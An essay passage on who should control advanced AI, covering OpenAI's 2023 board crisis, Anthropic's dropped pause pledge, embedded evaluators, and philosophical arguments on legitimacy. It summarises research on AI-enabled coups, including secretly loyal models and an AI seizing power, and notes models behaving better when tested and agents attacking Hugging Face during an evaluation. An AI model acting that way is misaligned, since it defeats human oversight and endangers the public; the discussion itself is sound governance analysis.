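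The third objection is that withdrawal can leave a worse pool of candidates. Suppose ten people could lead a safety team, and six would do it well. If self-doubt leads five of those six to withdraw, and none of the other four, the share of good candidates falls from 60% to 20%. Arendt thought that withdrawal could weaken those who stayed, but it hardly affects a company with plenty of applicants.

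This is a good objection to withdrawing, but self-doubt doesn't require that. Yudkowsky's rule forbids cheating to get power, and accepting a post that an employer openly offers isn't cheating. The researcher can take the post and ask for limits on it, such as a fixed term and a colleague with the power to overrule her. But limits that only conscientious people ask for won't restrain anyone else, so the company would have to impose them on everyone who holds the post.

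### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI gave its non-profit board this kind of power over its chief executive. The directors' duty was to the company's mission, not to its investors. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Vox Media describes this as an accusation of lying. A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI found that trust had broken down between Altman and the directors, but that his conduct hadn't made his removal necessary.

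Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. Many owned shares they expected to sell soon at a high price. Altman returned after five days, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The check failed, although the directors had full legal authority to dismiss Altman. The company couldn't run without its staff, and the directors had given them almost no reasons for the dismissal. The failure suggests that a board needs the support of people who could leave, or of a government that can enforce the board's decisions. It leaves open whether the directors were right about Altman.

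OpenAI's current arrangement involves the government a little more, through the agreement with California's attorney general. The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. In the discussion of Paul Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, one reader noted that nine people, including Altman, sit on both the non-profit's board and the company's. Only Christiano and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sit on the non-profit's board alone. Another reader pointed out that most of the danger comes from training and internal use, before any release. Christiano wants outsiders to judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

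Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's board shows how hard it is to find independent people. He gives the board an informed critic, but he also advises the US government on AI. Because of his seat, he will no longer take part in the government's work on OpenAI or on evaluating any company's models, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its 2023 responsible scaling policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a new version dropped this promise, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

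A serious argument for the change is that stopping alone may achieve little if a careless rival carries on. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers cut safety because they fear losing to each other, so the new version withdraws the promise when the temptation to cut safety is greatest. Because Anthropic wrote the promise and could also rewrite it, the ambition that the promise was meant to restrain could have influenced the decision to drop it, though nobody outside the company can tell whether it did.

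Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down since then, most recently by postponing its next model, though no promise required it to. On this record, the pledge was a poor guide to whether the company would slow down.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic also publishes long reports on the risks of its models. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that this isn't enough, because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In September Amodei proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, much as bank supervisors work beside a bank's staff. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do this too.

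Evaluators used to test a model mainly when it was finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a dangerous model may do damage inside the company long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, and a model that notices it is being tested may behave better than usual. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it stood to gain work from its proposal for embedded evaluators. But the attack on Hugging Face supports its argument, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an evaluation.

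Alberto mentions in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some people read Amodei's proposal as marketing before Anthropic's stock offering. Outsiders don't need to know his motives if evaluators can see everything and publish what they find, but people soon disputed whether evaluators can do so.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared trade secrets would reach their rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information,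 not to approve whole reports.

That month OpenAI also dismissed three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will learn less from the staff, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

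On 15 October Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its results and that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess. A month later OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce.

The table compares what Amodei proposed with what Apollo received from OpenAI. The proposal's terms come from Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). Apollo's terms come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

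| Question | Amodei's proposal | OpenAI's agreement with Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| How long do evaluators stay? | Permanently | Four months, with a team of six |
| What can they see? | Roughly what the company's own risk teams see | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Can they use what employees tell them? | They have direct access to staff | They can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently |
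| What can the company remove from reports? | Sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | The same, and Apollo may explain how the gaps affect its conclusions |

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators, but says the agreements fall short of what Altman promised in September. He reports that former safety researchers at OpenAI consider the conditions unacceptable. The limits on access seem more worrying than the rules on redaction, since Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI has removed something or refused to confirm it, but can't warn them about records it never knew existed.

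Money may also make evaluators less independent. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked, in comments to CNBC, who would pay them. The companies currently choose their evaluators, and a group that hopes for another contract has some reason to be lenient. If evaluators come to share a company's wishes, their agreement will add as little as the agreement of the colleague who wanted what the researcher wanted.

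Even good evaluators can only report what they find. *Infobae* pointed out in September that Anthropic had promised on its own to let others watch it, but not to slow down. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on frontier developers, describes four ways to connect test results to an actual halt:

1. Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure.
2. Developers agree in advance on conditions for pausing.
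3. They share one auditor, and all pause if any developer's model fails.
4. The law requires tests, and a pause if they reveal dangerous abilities.

Anthropic's old pledge was voluntary, as is the White House accord. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei has also called for a law under which a government agency could block or withdraw a dangerous model after outside tests. Such an agency could make mistakes, but the companies couldn't rewrite its powers whenever they fell behind a rival.

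### Ngo's principles

Until such a law exists, outside checks depend heavily on what individual employees will put up with. Richard Ngo proposes some principles for these employees in *What just happened?*, his history of the field.

His first is to assume you are choosing for many more people than yourself. Other people may copy you, or reason as you do and reach the same decision independently. Your choice also helps set norms for your field. If you are unsure how much influence you have, it's safer to overestimate it, because your actions matter more if you turn out to have a lot.

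Suppose, with invented figures, that each safety researcher who joins a company does 5 units of good. But 100 of them together make the company respectable enough to raise money and build faster, which does 800 units of harm. Each can truthfully say that her own arrival barely affected the company's reputation, yet together they have done 500 units of good and 800 of harm, a net harm of 300. Ngo thinks people who followed his principle would be much less likely to join a harmful organisation in order to soften its effects, or to race because they consider themselves the good side.

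He admits that the principle is blunt, especially for people in unusual positions. For example, if everybody with doubts refused to join a company's safety board, the board would have no doubters. A reader of Christiano's statement suggested that some thoughtful people should work inside powerful institutions and give up their public voice, while others stay outside and speak freely. The researcher could accept this and still follow Ngo's principle by asking how many people like her should work inside, rather than whether all of them should. Another reader asked why everyone assumes that a person has to choose between the two.

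Ngo also expects people who want to improve the world to sometimes move away from money, prestige or power. Jan Kulveit replied that this is hard to keep up, because most people who repeatedly give up rewards gradually find reasons to believe that the rewarding choice was right. Ngo praises Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and warned the public about it. Kulveit pointed out that a more cautious Kokotajlo would never have joined, and few people would then have listened to him. Kulveit would rather change the incentives than depend on self-sacrifice.

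Ngo's other, less demanding principle is that people should say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and later either admit that events have disproved those beliefs or explain why they no longer rely on them. He prefers statements by individuals because no particular person is accountable for what a group says. Ngo argues that if Amodei had said publicly that he intended Anthropic not to advance the frontier, employees and outsiders could have responded when it began to do so.

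This principle would have made Anthropic's change of policy in February easier to judge but wouldn't have prevented it. A person or company can state a condition, watch it fail and announce a new one. The researcher can make that harder for herself by choosing a condition that somebody else can check. Before she starts, she might write that she will resign if the company removes an evaluator's finding because it is unfavourable, and give the note to a friend outside the company with permission to publish it. If she later decides that a redaction was reasonable, she will have to persuade her friend, who doesn't own shares in the company.

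## Whether good intentions give anyone the right to steer

Suppose the friend never finds anything to publish, because the researcher's motives are pure and her judgement is sound. She comes to run a frontier developer and uses its models to steer the world towards the future that really is best. People in Lagos and Lima have to live in that future, although they never chose her and can't dismiss her, and they may have a complaint even if she gets everything right.

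### Being right and being the boss

Plato thought that those who know best should rule. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) breaks a modern version of his argument into steps:

1. Political questions have true answers.
2. Only a small elite knows them.
3. If political questions have true answers, the people who know them should rule.

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them, but he denies that knowing better gives this elite the right to rule. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more medicine than her patient, but her right to operate on him comes mainly from his consent.

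Most people never consented to their government either, so Estlund needs another source of authority. He argues that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view, which excludes crazy or vicious ones. So a racist's objection to equality doesn't count. But a sensible person can doubt that someone is an expert, and her doubt defeats his claim to rule her. Even if the pope knows God's will, Estlund says, it doesn't follow that anyone may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Well-informed people disagree about the danger from AI at least as reasonably as they disagree about religion.

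Estlund doesn't base democracy's authority on fairness alone, since flipping a coin would be just as fair and much easier. He compares democracy to trial by jury, whose verdicts bind people partly because juries do better than chance. A vigilante who punishes an acquitted man acts wrongly even if the man was guilty. A founder who used a powerful model to disable his rivals' computers, after a legislature had refused to stop those rivals, would be much like that vigilante.

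The economist Bryan Caplan replied, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that "because I know best" is a better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to a circular defense of democracy. Other critics say that reasonable people can object to democracy too, so the test would leave no government legitimate. These objections are serious for Estlund but don't help the founder much, because Caplan's answer works only for someone who really does know best, and the heads of rival companies can't all know best.

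### The kind master

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) explains why people might object to a ruler who never makes a mistake. Pettit, a political philosopher, says that one person dominates another if she can interfere in his choices as she pleases, without having to answer to him. A slave with a kind master may never receive an unwelcome order, but he is still unfree, because he depends on the master's goodwill and has good reason to flatter him. On this view, a company that controlled superintelligence would dominate everybody, even if it gave each person a long and happy life.

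Pettit accepts some interference. A law that citizens can contest and change restricts them without dominating them. The researcher doesn't dominate anyone either when she publishes a test or gives evidence to a committee, since her audience can ignore her.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have objected that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a slave whose master will almost certainly leave him alone is freer than Pettit allows. Thomas Simpson added in 2017 that a large enough group of citizens could always combine to oppress the rest, so if the mere ability to interfere counts as domination, nobody can ever be free. Both objections weaken Pettit's definition, but people who live under a kind founder still have reason to worry. He may change, or he may die or sell the company, and his power would then pass to somebody whose kindness nobody has tested.

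### The case for steering anyway

In an emergency, people sometimes have to obey someone they never chose. Estlund allows for this with what he calls normative consent, by which a person has authority over anyone who would be wrong to refuse it. In an example from his book *Democratic Authority* (2008), a flight attendant tells passengers to help the injured after a plane crash. Estlund thinks she has authority even over a passenger who refuses her direction, because he is wrong to refuse. If superintelligence is close and very dangerous, people might be equally wrong to refuse direction from those who understand it.

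But after a plane crash, the passengers can see the wreckage, only one person is giving orders, and her authority ends when the ambulances arrive. In AI, several people are giving contradictory orders, some of the people affected deny that there is an emergency, and those giving the orders were in control when it began.

A better argument for steering is that the proper institutions don't exist. No body represents everyone an AI catastrophe might kill. Congress can regulate American companies, but Nigerians can't vote in its elections, and neither can people who haven't been born. When Congress does nothing, it also imposes a risk on people who had no say. So nobody can reasonably demand that a person get everyone's permission before she does anything that affects them. This justifies temporary measures that others can inspect and reverse, such as holding back a dangerous model while governments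 negotiate, but it doesn't justify settling a question permanently before an institution exists that could decide it.

People also defend steering by pointing to someone worse who is ready to act. William MacAskill, one of the two philosophers behind the Paralysis Argument, discussed this in a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin. He said that many people who worry about human extinction favour concentrating power during the most dangerous period, and he called this "not an insane view". The unilateralist's curse gives this view some support, since a catastrophe is more likely when more groups can cause one.

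MacAskill nevertheless wants power widely distributed. He thinks any single ruler would probably have mistaken moral views, even after reflecting on them, and that those who reach absolute power, such as Stalin, Hitler and Mao, tend to be worse than average. People with great power also hear fewer objections from equals. This weakens the argument that good people should take control before worse people do. That argument compares a kind ruler with a cruel one, but a plan that concentrates power has to work no matter who ends up holding it.

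### A community that gathers power

In 2024, while still at OpenAI, Richard Ngo wrote in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking". He meant that its members tend to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever their motives. They raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, favour people who share their worries for jobs and grants, and try to control how AI systems get their values. Every group that achieves anything does some of this, but Ngo thought AI safety did more of it than most advocacy groups because its members care so much about results, feel great urgency and focus on elites.

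He also argued that societies resist attempts to gain power largely regardless of the motives behind them. His examples were the attacks on billionaire philanthropy and the movement to speed up AI that formed around freely available models. He thought this resistance was sensible because people often decide to seek power first and invent good reasons for it later.

Ngo recommended informing the public, working against concentrated power, and caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than about whether they already fear AI. He later added that people should make contributions that help if the rest of the world cooperates, advice he thought might matter most in practice. Someone who instead thinks it is her job to "ensure" a good outcome will want to control other people, because they might spoil her plan. When they resist, she worries more and tries harder to control them.

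Ngo disclosed his job in the post only after readers complained. One said much of what he called power-seeking was people trying to stop his employer from gaining more power than any company in history. Another asked how he knew that the AI safety community sought more power than the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society, and he had no measurements. A third argued that someone who asks the US government to restrict AI hardly gains power herself. Ngo thought most proposed safety rules would let AI safety people decide which models companies may build.

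Will Aldred suggested that safety advocates should also get better at winning power struggles, though he admitted this would be uncooperative. A later reviewer of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* accepted Ngo's factual claims but thought his advice was nearly useless. The reviewer believed that however tactfully campaigners behave, American politics will polarise any issue voters care about unless the country changes its electoral system.

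Ngo's description seems broadly right as a prediction of how outsiders will react. As a criticism, though, it groups together very different kinds of power. Voters can reverse a law that safety advocates helped write, but not the values that a few employees have trained into a model everyone uses.

### Seizing power with AI

Hannah Arendt argued that a ruler is helpless without his officials. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end this dependence, because AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials who might refuse to cooperate. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, each with a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.004%. If AI reduces the number needed to 20, that chance rises to about 82%.

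Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to him alone. Someone could secretly make a model loyal to himself while it appears to serve everyone, and the model might pass this loyalty on to the models it helps build. Or a few people could have sole access to the best systems for hacking, planning or designing weapons. To prevent this, they want developers to forbid their models from helping with coups, look for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the strongest systems so that each can check the others.

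Their argument describes how a seizure of power could work but doesn't show how likely one is. It still weakens the case for a pivotal act to stop all rivals, even by a well-meaning group, because the group would hold the capabilities that make a coup possible, and any member could use them against the rest. A reader of the work added that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI system carrying it out, with few people left to control it, which would make it easier for the system to take power for itself.

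### The Long Self-Correction

In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (24 July 2026), Wei Dai argues that people are too flawed to build very powerful AI, to supervise it, or to serve as the standard for its values. He lists eight flaws and says they would be hard to fix even with help from AI.

Several of the flaws he describes concern thinking. Every main theory of ethics has serious problems, people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and they don't understand what philosophy is well enough to know how to improve at it. They are also overconfident, and as examples he cites the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the early years of MIRI, a research institute that once hoped to build safe superintelligence itself. Other flaws concern motives. Besides the desire for status, he mentions the desire for power, which drives much human behaviour but which people rarely discuss when they plan the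 future. Flattery, plausible arguments and hero worship also easily mislead people. He thinks people trust partial solutions, such as making sure that the right people win the AI race, because they underestimate all these flaws.

He thinks a pause in AI development is inadequate because its supporters usually want time to make AI safer, while he thinks people themselves are unsafe. He has a similar complaint about the "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity would settle its values before doing anything irreversible. The name suggests that people mainly need more time to think, but they may think badly in ways that more time won't fix.

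He takes hope from the progress people have made on these flaws over many centuries, which was limited and happened for reasons he calls mysterious. He wants to preserve the conditions that allowed this progress and "not give anyone or anything the power to permanently derail" it. People might eventually be fit to reshape the universe, though he warns that the process may fail.

Some readers disputed the list. One thought that FTX showed fraud and bad incentives more than philosophical overconfidence. The same reader defended competition for status, arguing that it motivates most people to do anything at all, and thought the most important flaw was poor large-scale cooperation.

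### Whether safety comes first

Toby Ord, the philosopher who described the Long Reflection in *The Precipice* (2020), wrote in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* that he agreed with much of it and saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He had always pictured the Long Reflection as a messy process involving politics, religion and civil society as well as philosophy, and he would be wary of giving it a formal structure. It would postpone only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or settling the galaxy. Ord thinks it should ideally last thousands of years. By his calculation, humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of its future.

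Ord and Wei Dai still disagree about the order. Ord would first make humanity safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, and then let it think. Wei Dai believes humanity can't be safe until the correction is mostly complete, because flawed people could drift permanently into bad values or end the process early out of overconfidence.

If each year carries a probability r of permanent disaster, the chance of lasting T years is

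(1 − r)ᵀ

If the annual risk of catastrophe is one in 1,000, humanity has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 years. If it is one in 10,000, the chance is about 90%. Ord wants to lower the annual risk before the long wait begins. Wei Dai doubts that people can lower it far enough while they are so easily misled. Ord conceded that his neat sequence was a simplification, but answered that bad sets of values would probably develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. That seems plausible for the past, when ideas spread slowly and empires fell. It is less plausible if a government can use AI to watch and persuade everyone at once.

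Other readers doubted that any process of reflection deserves trust. One argued that a person's chosen way of reflecting is only a rough guide to what she values, and that where it leads may depend on which books she reads first. She could end up like a teenager who decides to become a doctor to make her parents proud, trains for ten years and hates the work. The doctor can still change career, but a civilisation that has remade itself may not be able to change course. This reader preferred to let many people with different blind spots correct one another, starting with changes that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty. The reader also considered tying the future to the values of 2026 as a safeguard, but noted that if past societies had done the same with their own values, wives would have had to obey their husbands for ever.

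Another reader denied that people have hidden true values to discover, since they partly invent their values when they meet new situations. A third thought that most moral progress has come from technology. This reader argued that rich people no longer need slaves, and that people who are cruel in public can be caught on camera and punished, but that the same people pay for cruelty to animals when they don't have to see it. If that is right, moral progress could reverse when incentives change. Someone else asked how anyone would know when humans had become safe, and got no convincing answer.

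One reader proposed the less demanding aim of keeping mistakes small and slow enough for people to survive and correct. This is easier to defend than the full Long Self-Correction because nobody has to certify that humanity has finished improving.

### A place to stop on the way

*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) similarly proposes aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society can steer itself towards a very good future. Forethought, the research group that published the essay, presents the Long Reflection as one version of viatopia. MacAskill rejects designing an ideal society, because philosophers' utopias soon look horrible to later readers. Fixing obvious problems one at a time, on the other hand, could lead people to miss a threat to their survival. He compares his approach to the American Constitutional Convention of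 1787, which fixed a way of making decisions and left most decisions to later generations.

The comparison also shows how much people can decide by choosing a procedure. The Constitution protected the slave trade until 1808 and gave slaves no vote. People who design a viatopia would likewise have to choose who takes part. In MacAskill's version, they would make that choice after superintelligence exists, when a mistake might be much harder to undo. Wei Dai and Ord would rather postpone superintelligence until people know more.

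### Somebody has to hold the power

All three men want to keep the future open, and someone would have to do it. For the Long Self-Correction to last 1,000 years, an authority would have to stop every government, company and criminal from building superintelligence. It would need to inspect data centres and chip factories, and to use force against anyone who refused. The power to stop others from derailing human progress may also allow the authority to derail it.

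MacAskill has tried to design an international project to build superintelligence, led mainly by democracies. When Wiblin told him that some people found the idea dystopian, he agreed that it was in "huge tension" with his opposition to concentrated power. He said he was looking for the best version of such a project, which he thought would be safer than one run by the United States alone, because any single democracy might become authoritarian.

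If each of five countries independently had a 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would do so would be about 0.03%. But the chance that at least one would is about 67%, and the outcome would then depend on whether the others could restrain it. The chances may not be independent, since a technology that makes coups easier in one country makes them easier in the rest.

An agency that only forbids superintelligence would be less dangerous than a project that builds it. The agency could enforce its ban with inspectors, courts and ordinary police, and citizens and rival states know something about resisting these. Whoever controlled the project's superintelligence might face no effective resistance. But the agency would have to stay disciplined for much longer than the project, and a state that broke the ban and built superintelligence could overpower the agency.

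By Pettit's standard, either body would dominate people unless they could control it. Dividing its powers among countries helps, but a council of five governments can still dominate everyone who lives in other countries.

### Whether democratic control binds

In April 2026, after the attack on his house, Sam Altman wrote that the democratic process must remain "more powerful than companies". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* compares this with OpenAI's record. The company lobbied the European Union to weaken the AI Act and lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill on safety standards for frontier developers, which the governor then vetoed. It backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm if it published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm recklessly or intentionally. It also had a sheriff deliver a subpoena to the home of a campaigner for SB 53,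 a California transparency bill, as part of an inquiry into whether Elon Musk was influencing non-profits. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

A developer that spends heavily to shape the rules has more say over them than the people those rules are supposed to protect, even if it sincerely thinks a bill is badly written. Lobbying is still a normal part of democracy, and companies don't always get their way. SB 53, for example, became law in 2025.

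Companies have also tried consulting the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and trained an experimental model to follow the result. Anthropic kept its own rules for the Claude models it sold, and later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities. Facebook had gone further in 2009, when it promised to obey its users' votes on its policies if at least 30% of them took part. In December 2012 about 668,000 people voted, 88% of them against a proposal to abolish these votes. Facebook abolished the votes because turnout was less than 0.1% of its users.

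In both cases the company decided how much the vote would count. That matters more for AI than it did for Facebook. MacAskill expects AI systems to advise heads of state and do much of the world's work, and a handful of companies are now choosing those systems' characters. Joe Carlsmith, who helps Anthropic choose Claude's character, may do it with great care, but the people who will take Claude's advice didn't appoint him.

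A law can bind a company in a way that the company's own consultation can't. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general also does this to some extent. But an elected government may decline to pass a law, and the Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments. Estlund thinks that democratic decisions can bind people even when they are mistaken, within limits. On his view, American safety campaigners who lose a vote in Congress may keep arguing, refuse to work for the companies and try to win the next election, but they may not hack a data centre. His argument gives somebody in Lagos, who bears the same risk but had no vote, much less reason to defer.
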